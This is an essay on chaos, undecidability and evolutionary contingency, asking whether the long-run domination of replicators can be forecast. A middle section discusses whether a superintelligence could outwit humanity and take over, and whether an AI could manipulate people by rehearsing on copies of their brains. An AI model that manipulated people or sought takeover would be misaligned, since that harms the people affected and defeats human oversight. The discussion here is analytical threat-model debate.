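None of this quite fits the definition of chaos, which concerns arbitrarily small differences, because the smallest possible change on a grid is one whole cell. The effects also spread too slowly. As *Cellular Automata* points out, damage from one changed cell can advance only at a limited speed. In Life the limit is one cell per step, so after t steps the damage lies within a square 2t + 1 cells wide, and the number of changed cells can grow no faster than the square of time. A finite board also always ends in a cycle, so its long-run behavior is periodic, not chaotic.

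Researchers have adapted the idea in two ways. One is to change a small share of the cells, apply the rule once, and measure how much the difference, or "damage", has grown. If each changed cell leads to more than one changed cell on average, damage tends to spread, and researchers call the rule chaotic. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) uses a test like this on 50-by-50 grids whose cells play simple games with their neighbours, and averages 30 random starts for each set of payoffs. But *Damage spreading and Lyapunov exponents in cellular automata* describes the link between spreading damage and chaos as unclear.

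The other way, which *Predictability* describes, is to give distant differences less weight. Suppose we want to forecast one cell, and we know the state of every cell within N cells of it but nothing further out. We can define the error as 2^(−N). If the effects of the unknown cells move inward at v cells per step, the error after t steps is

```
2^(−(N − vt)) = 2^(−N) · 2^(vt)
```

By this measure the error grows exponentially, although the damage spreads at a constant speed, v. The forecast fails after N/v steps, when the effects arrive.

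In Life, v is at most 1, so knowing a square 2,001 cells wide is enough to forecast its central cell for 1,000 steps. Forecasting twice as long takes about four times as many cells. To forecast twice as many bounces of a pinball, we have to square the precision, for example from one part in a million to one part in a trillion. Life's cells are also either on or off, so we can know a finite pattern exactly, and every correct run of the R-pentomino stabilizes after 1,103 steps.

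### Three other barriers

If we know the R-pentomino exactly, chaos can't be the reason we have to run it to find out what it does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a different reason. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorts automata that occupy a single row of cells into four classes, according to how hard it is to predict them:

1. Nearly every start leads to the same uniform state.
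2. Separate, simple structures form, and a change in one cell affects only a limited region.
3. The pattern looks chaotic, and the effects of a change almost always keep spreading at a fixed speed.
4. Complicated local structures form, some of which last a long time or travel.

Forecasting a cell in a class 3 automaton further ahead requires knowing more of the starting cells. But Wolfram conjectures that, given those cells, a simple calculation may be enough. In an example from his 1983 article in *Los Alamos Science*, each cell turns on exactly when one, but not both, of its two neighbours is on. Changes in this automaton spread for ever, but after 1,024 steps each cell depends only on the two starting cells exactly 1,024 places to its left and right, by the same rule. One can calculate a cell's state after 1,000 steps from only 64 starting cells, without working out the steps in between.

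Wolfram expects no such short-cut for class 4 automata. In general, we could learn what they do only by carrying out the steps, or something equally laborious, so their behaviour would be unpredictable "even given complete initial information". He compares these automata to the Game of Life, which can run any computer program. Particular patterns may still have short-cuts. For example, we can work out where a lone glider will be after a trillion steps without running it.

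If a computation cannot be shortened, we can still get its answer by running it to the end. But some questions about the long run are undecidable, which means that no general method can answer them in every case. One is whether a given pattern in Life will ever die out. If it does, we will eventually find out by running it. If it is still going after a trillion steps, that alone doesn't show whether it will ever die out.

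No method can always predict whether a pattern in Life will eventually disappear. Someone could build a computer in Life that erased itself when its program finished, so we could use such a method to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

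We can still answer many individual questions despite undecidability. For one class 4 automaton, Wolfram worked out the fate of every starting pattern that fits within 20 cells. In larger samples, about 93 percent of patterns died out. On a finite board, we can in principle answer every such question, because the board has to enter a cycle.

Wolfram also warns that averages from class 4 automata may be misleading. A very long random row should contain a rare sequence that grows without limit, or even a self-reproducing "organism" that takes over its surroundings. Samples too small to contain one would give the wrong long-run average.

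Randomness in the laws is the remaining barrier to prediction. If the laws leave some events to chance, the same starting state can lead to several futures, so even perfect knowledge of that state is not enough. *Conway's game Life perturbed* (2025) proposes a version of Life in which a random cell flips very rarely, usually after a pattern has settled, and raises the question of whether any pattern could survive these flips forever.

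Chaos can magnify small random differences into large ones. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, some events on the scale of atoms are random, and a dozen bounces of a pinball can magnify a difference that small. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) argues that uncertainty below the Planck length could similarly make the motion of three large bodies random.

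What would remove each barrier differs:

| Barrier | Would knowing the exact start remove it? | Would a faster computer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Yes, in principle | No |
| Randomness in the laws | No | No |
| Computation that cannot be shortened | No | Yes, for any finite stretch of time |
| Undecidability | No | No |

### Whether greater intelligence helps

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask how close a superintelligence could come to Laplace's intelligence if it had unlimited thinking power but still had to obey the laws of physics.

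Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would severely limit prediction. Some errors could be reduced, but instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb the system, and quantum effects add uncertainty that nothing can remove. Because errors grow exponentially, each improvement extends the forecast by only a fixed amount. For example, after about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than past averages for the same place.

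AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that this unpredictability can limit how much a superintelligence could outperform people. Most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, computers have shown that much better play than ours is possible. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that depends on where the ball will go after many bounces, so the best possible player may not be much better than a good human.

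AI Impacts also applies the argument to people. It estimates that chaotic activity among neurons has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. If such activity affects what someone does, even the best possible copy of their brain would soon behave differently from them, and an AI couldn't reliably manipulate them by rehearsing on the copy. This conclusion is much less certain than the results about planets. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports both chaotic and regular activity at every scale, from molecules to societies, and says that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance.

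Several readers objected that intelligence is mainly about getting what one wants, which may not require forecasting the details. In the LessWrong thread *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter argued that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. In another thread, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reader argued similarly that skilled players keep the ball out of the places where it bounces unpredictably, so a limit on prediction need not limit skill equally. Heninger also accepts that players improve by avoiding chaos.

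The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos does limit prediction but would not stop a superintelligence from outwitting humanity and taking over. AI Impacts doesn't claim otherwise. It thinks people with narrower AI tools probably couldn't compete effectively with a superintelligence, since humans are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable. AI Impacts' argument works best against plans that need a long chain of exact predictions, such as changing someone's tone of voice today to cause a particular event years later.

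Chaos can make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. *Regional Control of Probabilistic Cellular Automata* (2018) suggests using this to steer a system with little effort. Laskar steered a simulated solar system this way in 1994. After simulating 500 million years, he shifted the resulting position by 15 metres in four different ways, ran each version for another 500 million years, and kept the one that stretched Mercury's orbit most. He then repeated the process from there. By the thirteenth round, less than 3.5 billion simulated years from the start, Mercury's eccentricity had passed 0.9 and the planet could hit Venus. Batygin and Laughlin repeated the experiment in *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) and also produced collisions.

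Laskar could choose the right shift because he could simulate several futures and compare them. Someone moving real planets would not know which 15-metre push to make, since its effects would appear long after the prediction horizon. They would have to push, measure the result while the forecast was still good, and push again. AI Impacts similarly thinks people could partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjusted their interventions daily. If uncertainty grows fivefold per bounce and a player can measure and correct the ball's path after every bounce, the error never exceeds five times what it was after the last correction.

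A forecaster who cannot intervene has to rely on statistics, but Heninger and Johnson describe two cases in which statistics also fail. The chaos may be non-stationary, meaning that the averages drift unpredictably, or multistable, meaning that the system settles into one of several kinds of long-run behaviour depending on how it starts. Averaging over many slightly different starting conditions gives a useful forecast for planets and trios of black holes. A world that could end up either full of replicators or covered in ash would be multistable, and averaging might give only the odds of each outcome.

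## Whether chaos defeats the prediction that replicators dominate

If replicators ever dominate the universe, they will do so long after every prediction horizon has passed. This suggests a short argument against forecasting the outcome:

1. The world is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially.
2. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so nobody can forecast the world's exact state past some horizon.
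3. Replicators would need millions or billions of years to dominate the universe, which is well past that horizon.
4. Therefore nobody can forecast whether replicators will dominate.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The second premise is about exact states, but domination is a coarse outcome that a vast number of exact states share. A forecaster in London can't say whether it will rain on 14 July ten years from now, but can safely say that July will be warmer than January, because the tilt of the Earth's axis ensures this for almost any weather that chaos might produce.

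If nearly all the starting states that fit the measurements lead to the same outcome, forecasting that outcome is safe however far the individual histories diverge. For example, the demons of the cyclic automaton take over every infinite random board, even though the borders between them depend on the details of the starting state.

A critic can rescue the argument only by showing that starting states too similar to tell apart can lead to different outcomes on the largest scale.

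### When small causes have large effects

In some systems, a small disturbance can change the end state. A ball that rolls off a sharp ridge comes to rest in one of two valleys, and a slight wind can decide which. Mathematicians call the set of starting states that lead to a given end state its basin of attraction. A forecaster can predict the end state if all the starting states that fit the measurements lie in one basin, but can only give odds if they lie in more than one.

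Better measurements may not help much, because chaos can fold the boundary very finely. If the measurement error is ε, the share of starts whose fate remains uncertain is roughly proportional to

```
ε^α
```

Measuring a thousand times more precisely cuts the uncertain share by a factor of a thousand if the boundary is smooth (α = 1), but only halves it if the boundary is finely folded with α = 0.1.

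The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought the history of life was sensitive in this way. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rerunning evolution from an early point and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. In a passage quoted in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, he argued that a major change at any step "would have altered the final result". Biologists call this dependence on earlier events historical contingency.

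In effect, Gould thought life had many possible end states, while Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thought it had few. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean, because life's problems have a limited number of engineering solutions.

Gould's view gives the critic a much better argument. If an accident too small to foresee can decide the large-scale outcome, averaging over possible histories gives only the odds of each. How much damage this does depends on what the forecast claims:

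- Some replicator or other will dominate.
- The dominant replicator will have certain traits, such as speed.
- A particular lineage will dominate.
- That lineage will use what it holds in a particular way.

### Chance at the start

The ash-clearing replicator imagined for the Game of Life shows why these forecasts differ. Each replicator has a 60 percent chance of copying itself successfully, which leaves two copies, and otherwise leaves none, independently of the others. In a deterministic world, these probabilities stand in for details too fine to measure, such as where a stray particle hits.

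Let q be the probability that the line from one founder eventually dies out. Either the founder fails, or it leaves two copies and both of their lines die out, so

```
q = 0.4 + 0.6 × q²
```

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller is the probability that a single founder's line dies out. With ten founders, the probability that every line dies out is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent.

If the line dies out, it almost always does so early. The line has a 40 percent chance of dying out in the first generation, a 65 percent chance of dying out within the first ten, and a less than 2 percent chance of dying out at any time after that. Once there are a million replicators, the next generation will number 1.2 million, give or take about a thousand. Early luck still affects how soon a line reaches a given size. If luck makes one line three times as big as another while both are small, it stays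 about six generations ahead.

With ten founders, a forecast that at least one line will survive is right 98 percent of the time, while a forecast that the seventh founder's line will survive is right only 33 percent of the time. The accidents that make the second forecast unreliable have little effect on the first.

This assumes the accidents are independent. A flaw in a shared design could destroy every replicator at once. If such a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening in each generation, a population of any size has a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 generations and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000. Spreading to many stars protects a lineage from local disasters but not from a flaw that every copy inherits.

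### Whether some replicator dominates

Living replicators can persist even when their numbers are chaotic. For *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (2008), Benincà, Huisman and colleagues studied 90 litres of Baltic Sea water in a laboratory tank, over a layer of sediment. The temperature, salinity and daily light cycle stayed constant. The tank contained bacteria, algae, and small animals that ate them or each other. The researchers sorted these organisms into ten groups and counted each group twice a week. Their analysis covers 2,319 days, with 690 data points per group.

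Although external conditions stayed constant, populations in the food web rose and fell by several powers of ten. A computer model trained on the counts predicted most groups well a few days ahead, but much less well 15 to 30 days ahead, or 5 to 15 plankton generations. Small differences grew by about 6 percent a day, so counting ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 40 days.

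The food web nevertheless lasted the whole experiment, hundreds to thousands of generations for most species. In Science 2.0's *Chaos in food webs*, Benincà says of long-term forecasts, "We can at best indicate within which boundaries species will fluctuate". Plankton records from 17 lakes and four marine sites suggest that broad groups are more stable and easier to forecast than narrow ones.

The experiment used only one tank, and three of the ten groups were missing from the counts so often that the team left them out of some analyses. The tank was also full of living things from the start. The experiment is good evidence that replicators can keep filling a world despite chaos, but it can't show whether they would take over a world in the first place.

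A takeover depends more on early accidents, and so on the number of independent attempts. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, a million attempts give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and ten million give 99.995 percent. In a universe with that many attempts, accidents would determine where and when the takeover began but would hardly affect whether it happened. If humanity is the only species within reach that could ever launch self-copying probes, a single accident could determine whether a takeover happens at all.

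The main doubts about this forecast have little to do with chaos. Nobody knows whether a probe can rebuild itself from an asteroid, or whether any pattern in the Game of Life can advance through ash. A successful experiment could answer either question, but measuring the starting state more precisely would not.

### Which traits the winner has

Selection should make some of the winner's traits predictable. *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* quotes Manfred Eigen, who derived the error threshold, as saying that evolution's optimising process is inevitable in principle, though the path it takes is not.

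The microbiologist Richard Lenski began testing this in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* grown from the same ancestor. Each lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that it can later revive. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the laboratory froze them because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

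*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that all twelve populations evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness. Fitness here means how fast a population grows compared with a rival in the same flask. Many genes mutated in several populations, but the exact changes to the DNA were rarely the same.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two forecasts of how fitness would continue to rise. Both came from curves that an earlier study had fitted to 50,000 generations of data. One curve levels off at a maximum, while the other rises for ever, but more and more slowly:

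```
w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095
```

Here w is the average fitness after t generations, relative to the ancestor's. Over the next 10,000 generations, the first curve predicted a gain of 0.5 percent and the second a gain of 1.7 percent. The team ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations and found a gain of 2.7 percent, with all nine improving. The second curve's forecast was too low, but chance could plausibly explain the difference.

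Selection can also erase the effects of history. In another experiment that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers took bacteria from all twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them the sugar maltose instead of glucose. At first, some grew far better than others, but after another 1,000 generations their fitness was much more similar.

Such parallels occur partly because useful mutations often have many chances to spread. Suppose a better variant leaves two copies with probability 0.7, instead of 0.6, and otherwise none. If it arises once, its line dies out 43 percent of the time. If it arises ten times, the chance of losing every line is about 1 in 5,000. Chance should therefore matter most for traits that arise very rarely.

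### The population that learned to eat citrate

One of Lenski's populations evolved such a trait. The medium in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, bacteria in that population began to feed on it, and the number of cells rose several-fold. None of the other eleven had done so after 65,000 generations.

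The trait might have required only a single very rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any flask, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again.

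The ability to eat citrate reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. According to the blog post *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008), the team found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. At least one earlier mutation had apparently made the trait easier to evolve.

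Competition also delayed citrate use, which took 15 years to appear (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). Eating citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but mutants that were much better at using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate eaters. Later mutations made eating citrate harmful, and others then made it slightly useful again. By then fewer strong competitors were appearing, so the citrate eaters survived long enough to improve.

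This result supports Gould because rare mutations changed a coarse outcome. The medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, so the other eleven populations left more than 90 percent of the potential food unused. If domination means holding most of the resources, these mutations determined whether the bacteria could dominate their flask.

The outcome might be much more predictable in a larger world. If each flask has a 1 in 12 chance of producing citrate eaters over this period, there is a 99.98 percent chance that at least one of a hundred flasks would do so. If the flasks were connected, the descendants of those bacteria could spread to the rest. The 1 in 12 figure is very rough, since it comes from a single success.

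The odds of a trait evolving also depend on the environment. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no more citrate-eating bacteria have arisen in Lenski's experiment in another 20 years. But their laboratory has produced them by selecting directly for that ability. A trait that seems like a fluke in one environment may therefore be fairly easy to evolve in another.

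### How far the parallels extend

Blount and colleagues found a similar mixture of repetition and accident in 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations in the same conditions usually changed in broadly the same direction, but they differed more in their genes than in their overall fitness. *Repeatability of evolution and genomic predictions of temperature adaptation in seed beetles* (2025) describes the same pattern in recent research. Traits often evolve repeatably, and often through the same molecular pathways, but which genes are involved can depend heavily on a population's history.

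Both patterns can occur in one experiment. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, a 2024 study of starving bacteria, found extreme parallelism alongside mutations that were useful only after certain others had occurred. This dependence also makes it harder to apply results from one lineage to another. According to *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species*, also from 2024, forecasting gets harder as lineages diverge genetically, because the same mutation can have different effects in each.

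This is a problem for forecasts about replicators that arise independently around different stars, since they may share no ancestor. Conway Morris is more optimistic. In *Evolution*, he points out that archaea and bacteria, two very distantly related groups of microbes, independently evolved similar ways of living in great heat and very salty water. He suggests that microbes on other worlds might therefore be unexpectedly predictable. However, even archaea and bacteria share an ancestor and much of their basic chemistry.

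### When evolution itself is chaotic

In Lenski's flasks, fitness mostly rose steadily. But traits can evolve chaotically, with no steady direction, if the best trait depends on what everyone else is like. A preference for one kind of food, for example, is more useful when few others share it, so a population changes the conditions it is adapting to as it adapts.

Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, modelled this for a population with d traits:

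```
dx_i/dt = Σ b_ij · x_j  +  Σ a_ijk · x_j · x_k  −  x_i³
```

x_i is the population's current value for trait i. The first two terms describe how selection on that trait depends on the population's traits, singly and in pairs, and the last term pulls extreme values back towards zero. Ispolatov and Doebeli chose the numbers b and a at random. For most values of d, they tried 50 sets of these numbers, each from four starting points.

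With few traits, the population usually settled down. Chaos became fairly common at around 15 traits and was the most common outcome from about 35. Above 75 traits, almost every run was chaotic. Under chaos, two populations that started out nearly identical could end up with very different traits, even in an unchanging environment with no random events.

With enough traits, the share of time that a trait spent at each value followed the same three-peaked curve, whichever random numbers the model used. A forecaster could therefore still predict how often a trait would be in each range, though not what the population would be like on a given date.

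The model provides little evidence about whether replicators would survive, because its population can never die out. Its formula makes populations with extreme traits very small, so a real population might die out before completing the path. *Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2015) adds that equations of this type describe the limit of very large populations. In smaller populations, chance births and deaths would also affect the path. Nobody knows how many traits in real organisms interact strongly enough to count towards d.

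A later model also suggests that the chaos may be temporary. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (Doebeli and Ispolatov, 2017) models a lineage that can split into several competing ones, mostly using two to four traits. Evolution was often simple when there were few lineages, and fast and irregular at intermediate numbers. It tended to settle down as the community approached the greatest diversity it could support, because each lineage then had little room to change. A new kind of trait, such as flight, could make room for more lineages and start another irregular period.

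Judging by these models, chaos would affect a forecast that the dominant replicators will be fast less than a forecast of how they will fight. At a frontier with plenty of empty stars, arriving sooner helps a lineage whatever the others are like, so selection should keep favouring speed. Behind the frontier, the best weapons and the best defences depend on each other.

### Which lineage wins, and what it does

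Forecasting which lineage will have the winning traits is harder. Blount and colleagues describe a contest between two lineages in another of Lenski's flasks, in which the eventual winner was at first less fit than the loser. When researchers replayed the contest many times, the lineage that started out less fit tended to win because it was more likely to produce very useful mutations. A forecaster who knew this could have picked the winner, even though current fitness favored the loser.

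Sometimes even replaying evolution fails to reproduce the original outcome. In the flask with the citrate eaters, bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations and then disappeared. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the citrate eaters had evolved to outcompete the other bacteria. They restarted the population from two frozen samples, twenty times each, and ran every replay for 500 generations. The missing lineage survived in all forty replays and could even reinvade the population from which it had vanished. Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare disturbance in the laboratory had probably wiped it out.

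The citrate eaters survived, so a forecast that bacteria would dominate the flask would still have been right. But a forecast that both lineages would survive would have failed because of an accident unrelated to either lineage's traits.

How the winners use their territory could be even harder to predict. Selection acts on a lineage's aims only if they affect how well it spreads or survives. Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts, for example, would spread almost equally fast but use their stars quite differently. If a lineage dominates because it was founded first, its use of a galaxy might depend on a few lines of instructions that someone wrote before the first launch.

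Some forecasts about resource use are safer because they hold for nearly any aim a lineage might have. A lineage that uses most of a star's light must give off waste heat, whether it spends the energy on happy lives or on more probes. We could therefore predict the waste heat with far more confidence than we could predict what the energy is used for.

### Whether control makes the world more predictable

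So far, replicators have been vulnerable to small disturbances, but many also correct them. Cells repair their DNA, and a probe can compare several copies of its instructions. A replicator that controls its surroundings could correct disturbances on a much larger scale, which would make those surroundings more predictable.

By Laskar's estimate, a 15-metre error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years. Suppose a civilisation measured that position to within 15 metres every 10 million years and nudged the planet back to its planned position each time. The error would then never exceed about 150 metres. Anyone who knew the plan could predict the Earth's position a billion years ahead, about ten times further than Laskar's horizon, as long as the civilisation lasted and kept to the plan.

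But controllers can also make otherwise reliable forecasts fail. Left alone, Mercury will very probably keep an orbit much like its present one for 5 billion years, but Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan would use up the planet in decades. Once someone can carry out such a plan, a forecast about Mercury depends mostly on what they want.

A controlled system is therefore less sensitive to physical disturbances but can be much more sensitive to the controller's aims. If a small accident changes the founders' aims, accurate copying preserves the change, and their descendants may act on the changed aims at every star they reach. We could predict in detail what a reliable controller would do, but only once we knew its aims.

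Several controllers may be much less predictable than one, even if they have the same goal. Suppose a controller overcorrects slightly, so that when an object is 10 metres off course, it pushes the object back 12 metres. The object is now 2 metres off on the other side, and further corrections soon shrink the error to almost nothing. If a second controller responds in the same way without allowing for the first, together they push the object back 24 metres. It is now 14 metres off on the other side, and the error grows by 40 percent with every correction until the controllers can push no harder.

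They could avoid this by coordinating, but rivals may have reasons not to. In a game such as rock, paper, scissors, a predictable player will lose to anyone who notices the pattern. The best strategy is to choose at random, so that nobody can predict any single move, even though each should come up about a third of the time. Competing lineages might likewise deliberately make their attacks and defences hard to predict.

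The plankton tank shows that self-correction by individuals doesn't necessarily make the whole system predictable. Every organism in it repaired its own damage and regulated its own chemistry, yet the size of each group still changed chaotically. Similarly, two lineages sharing a galaxy could each keep their machines to a strict plan while the border between them moved unpredictably.
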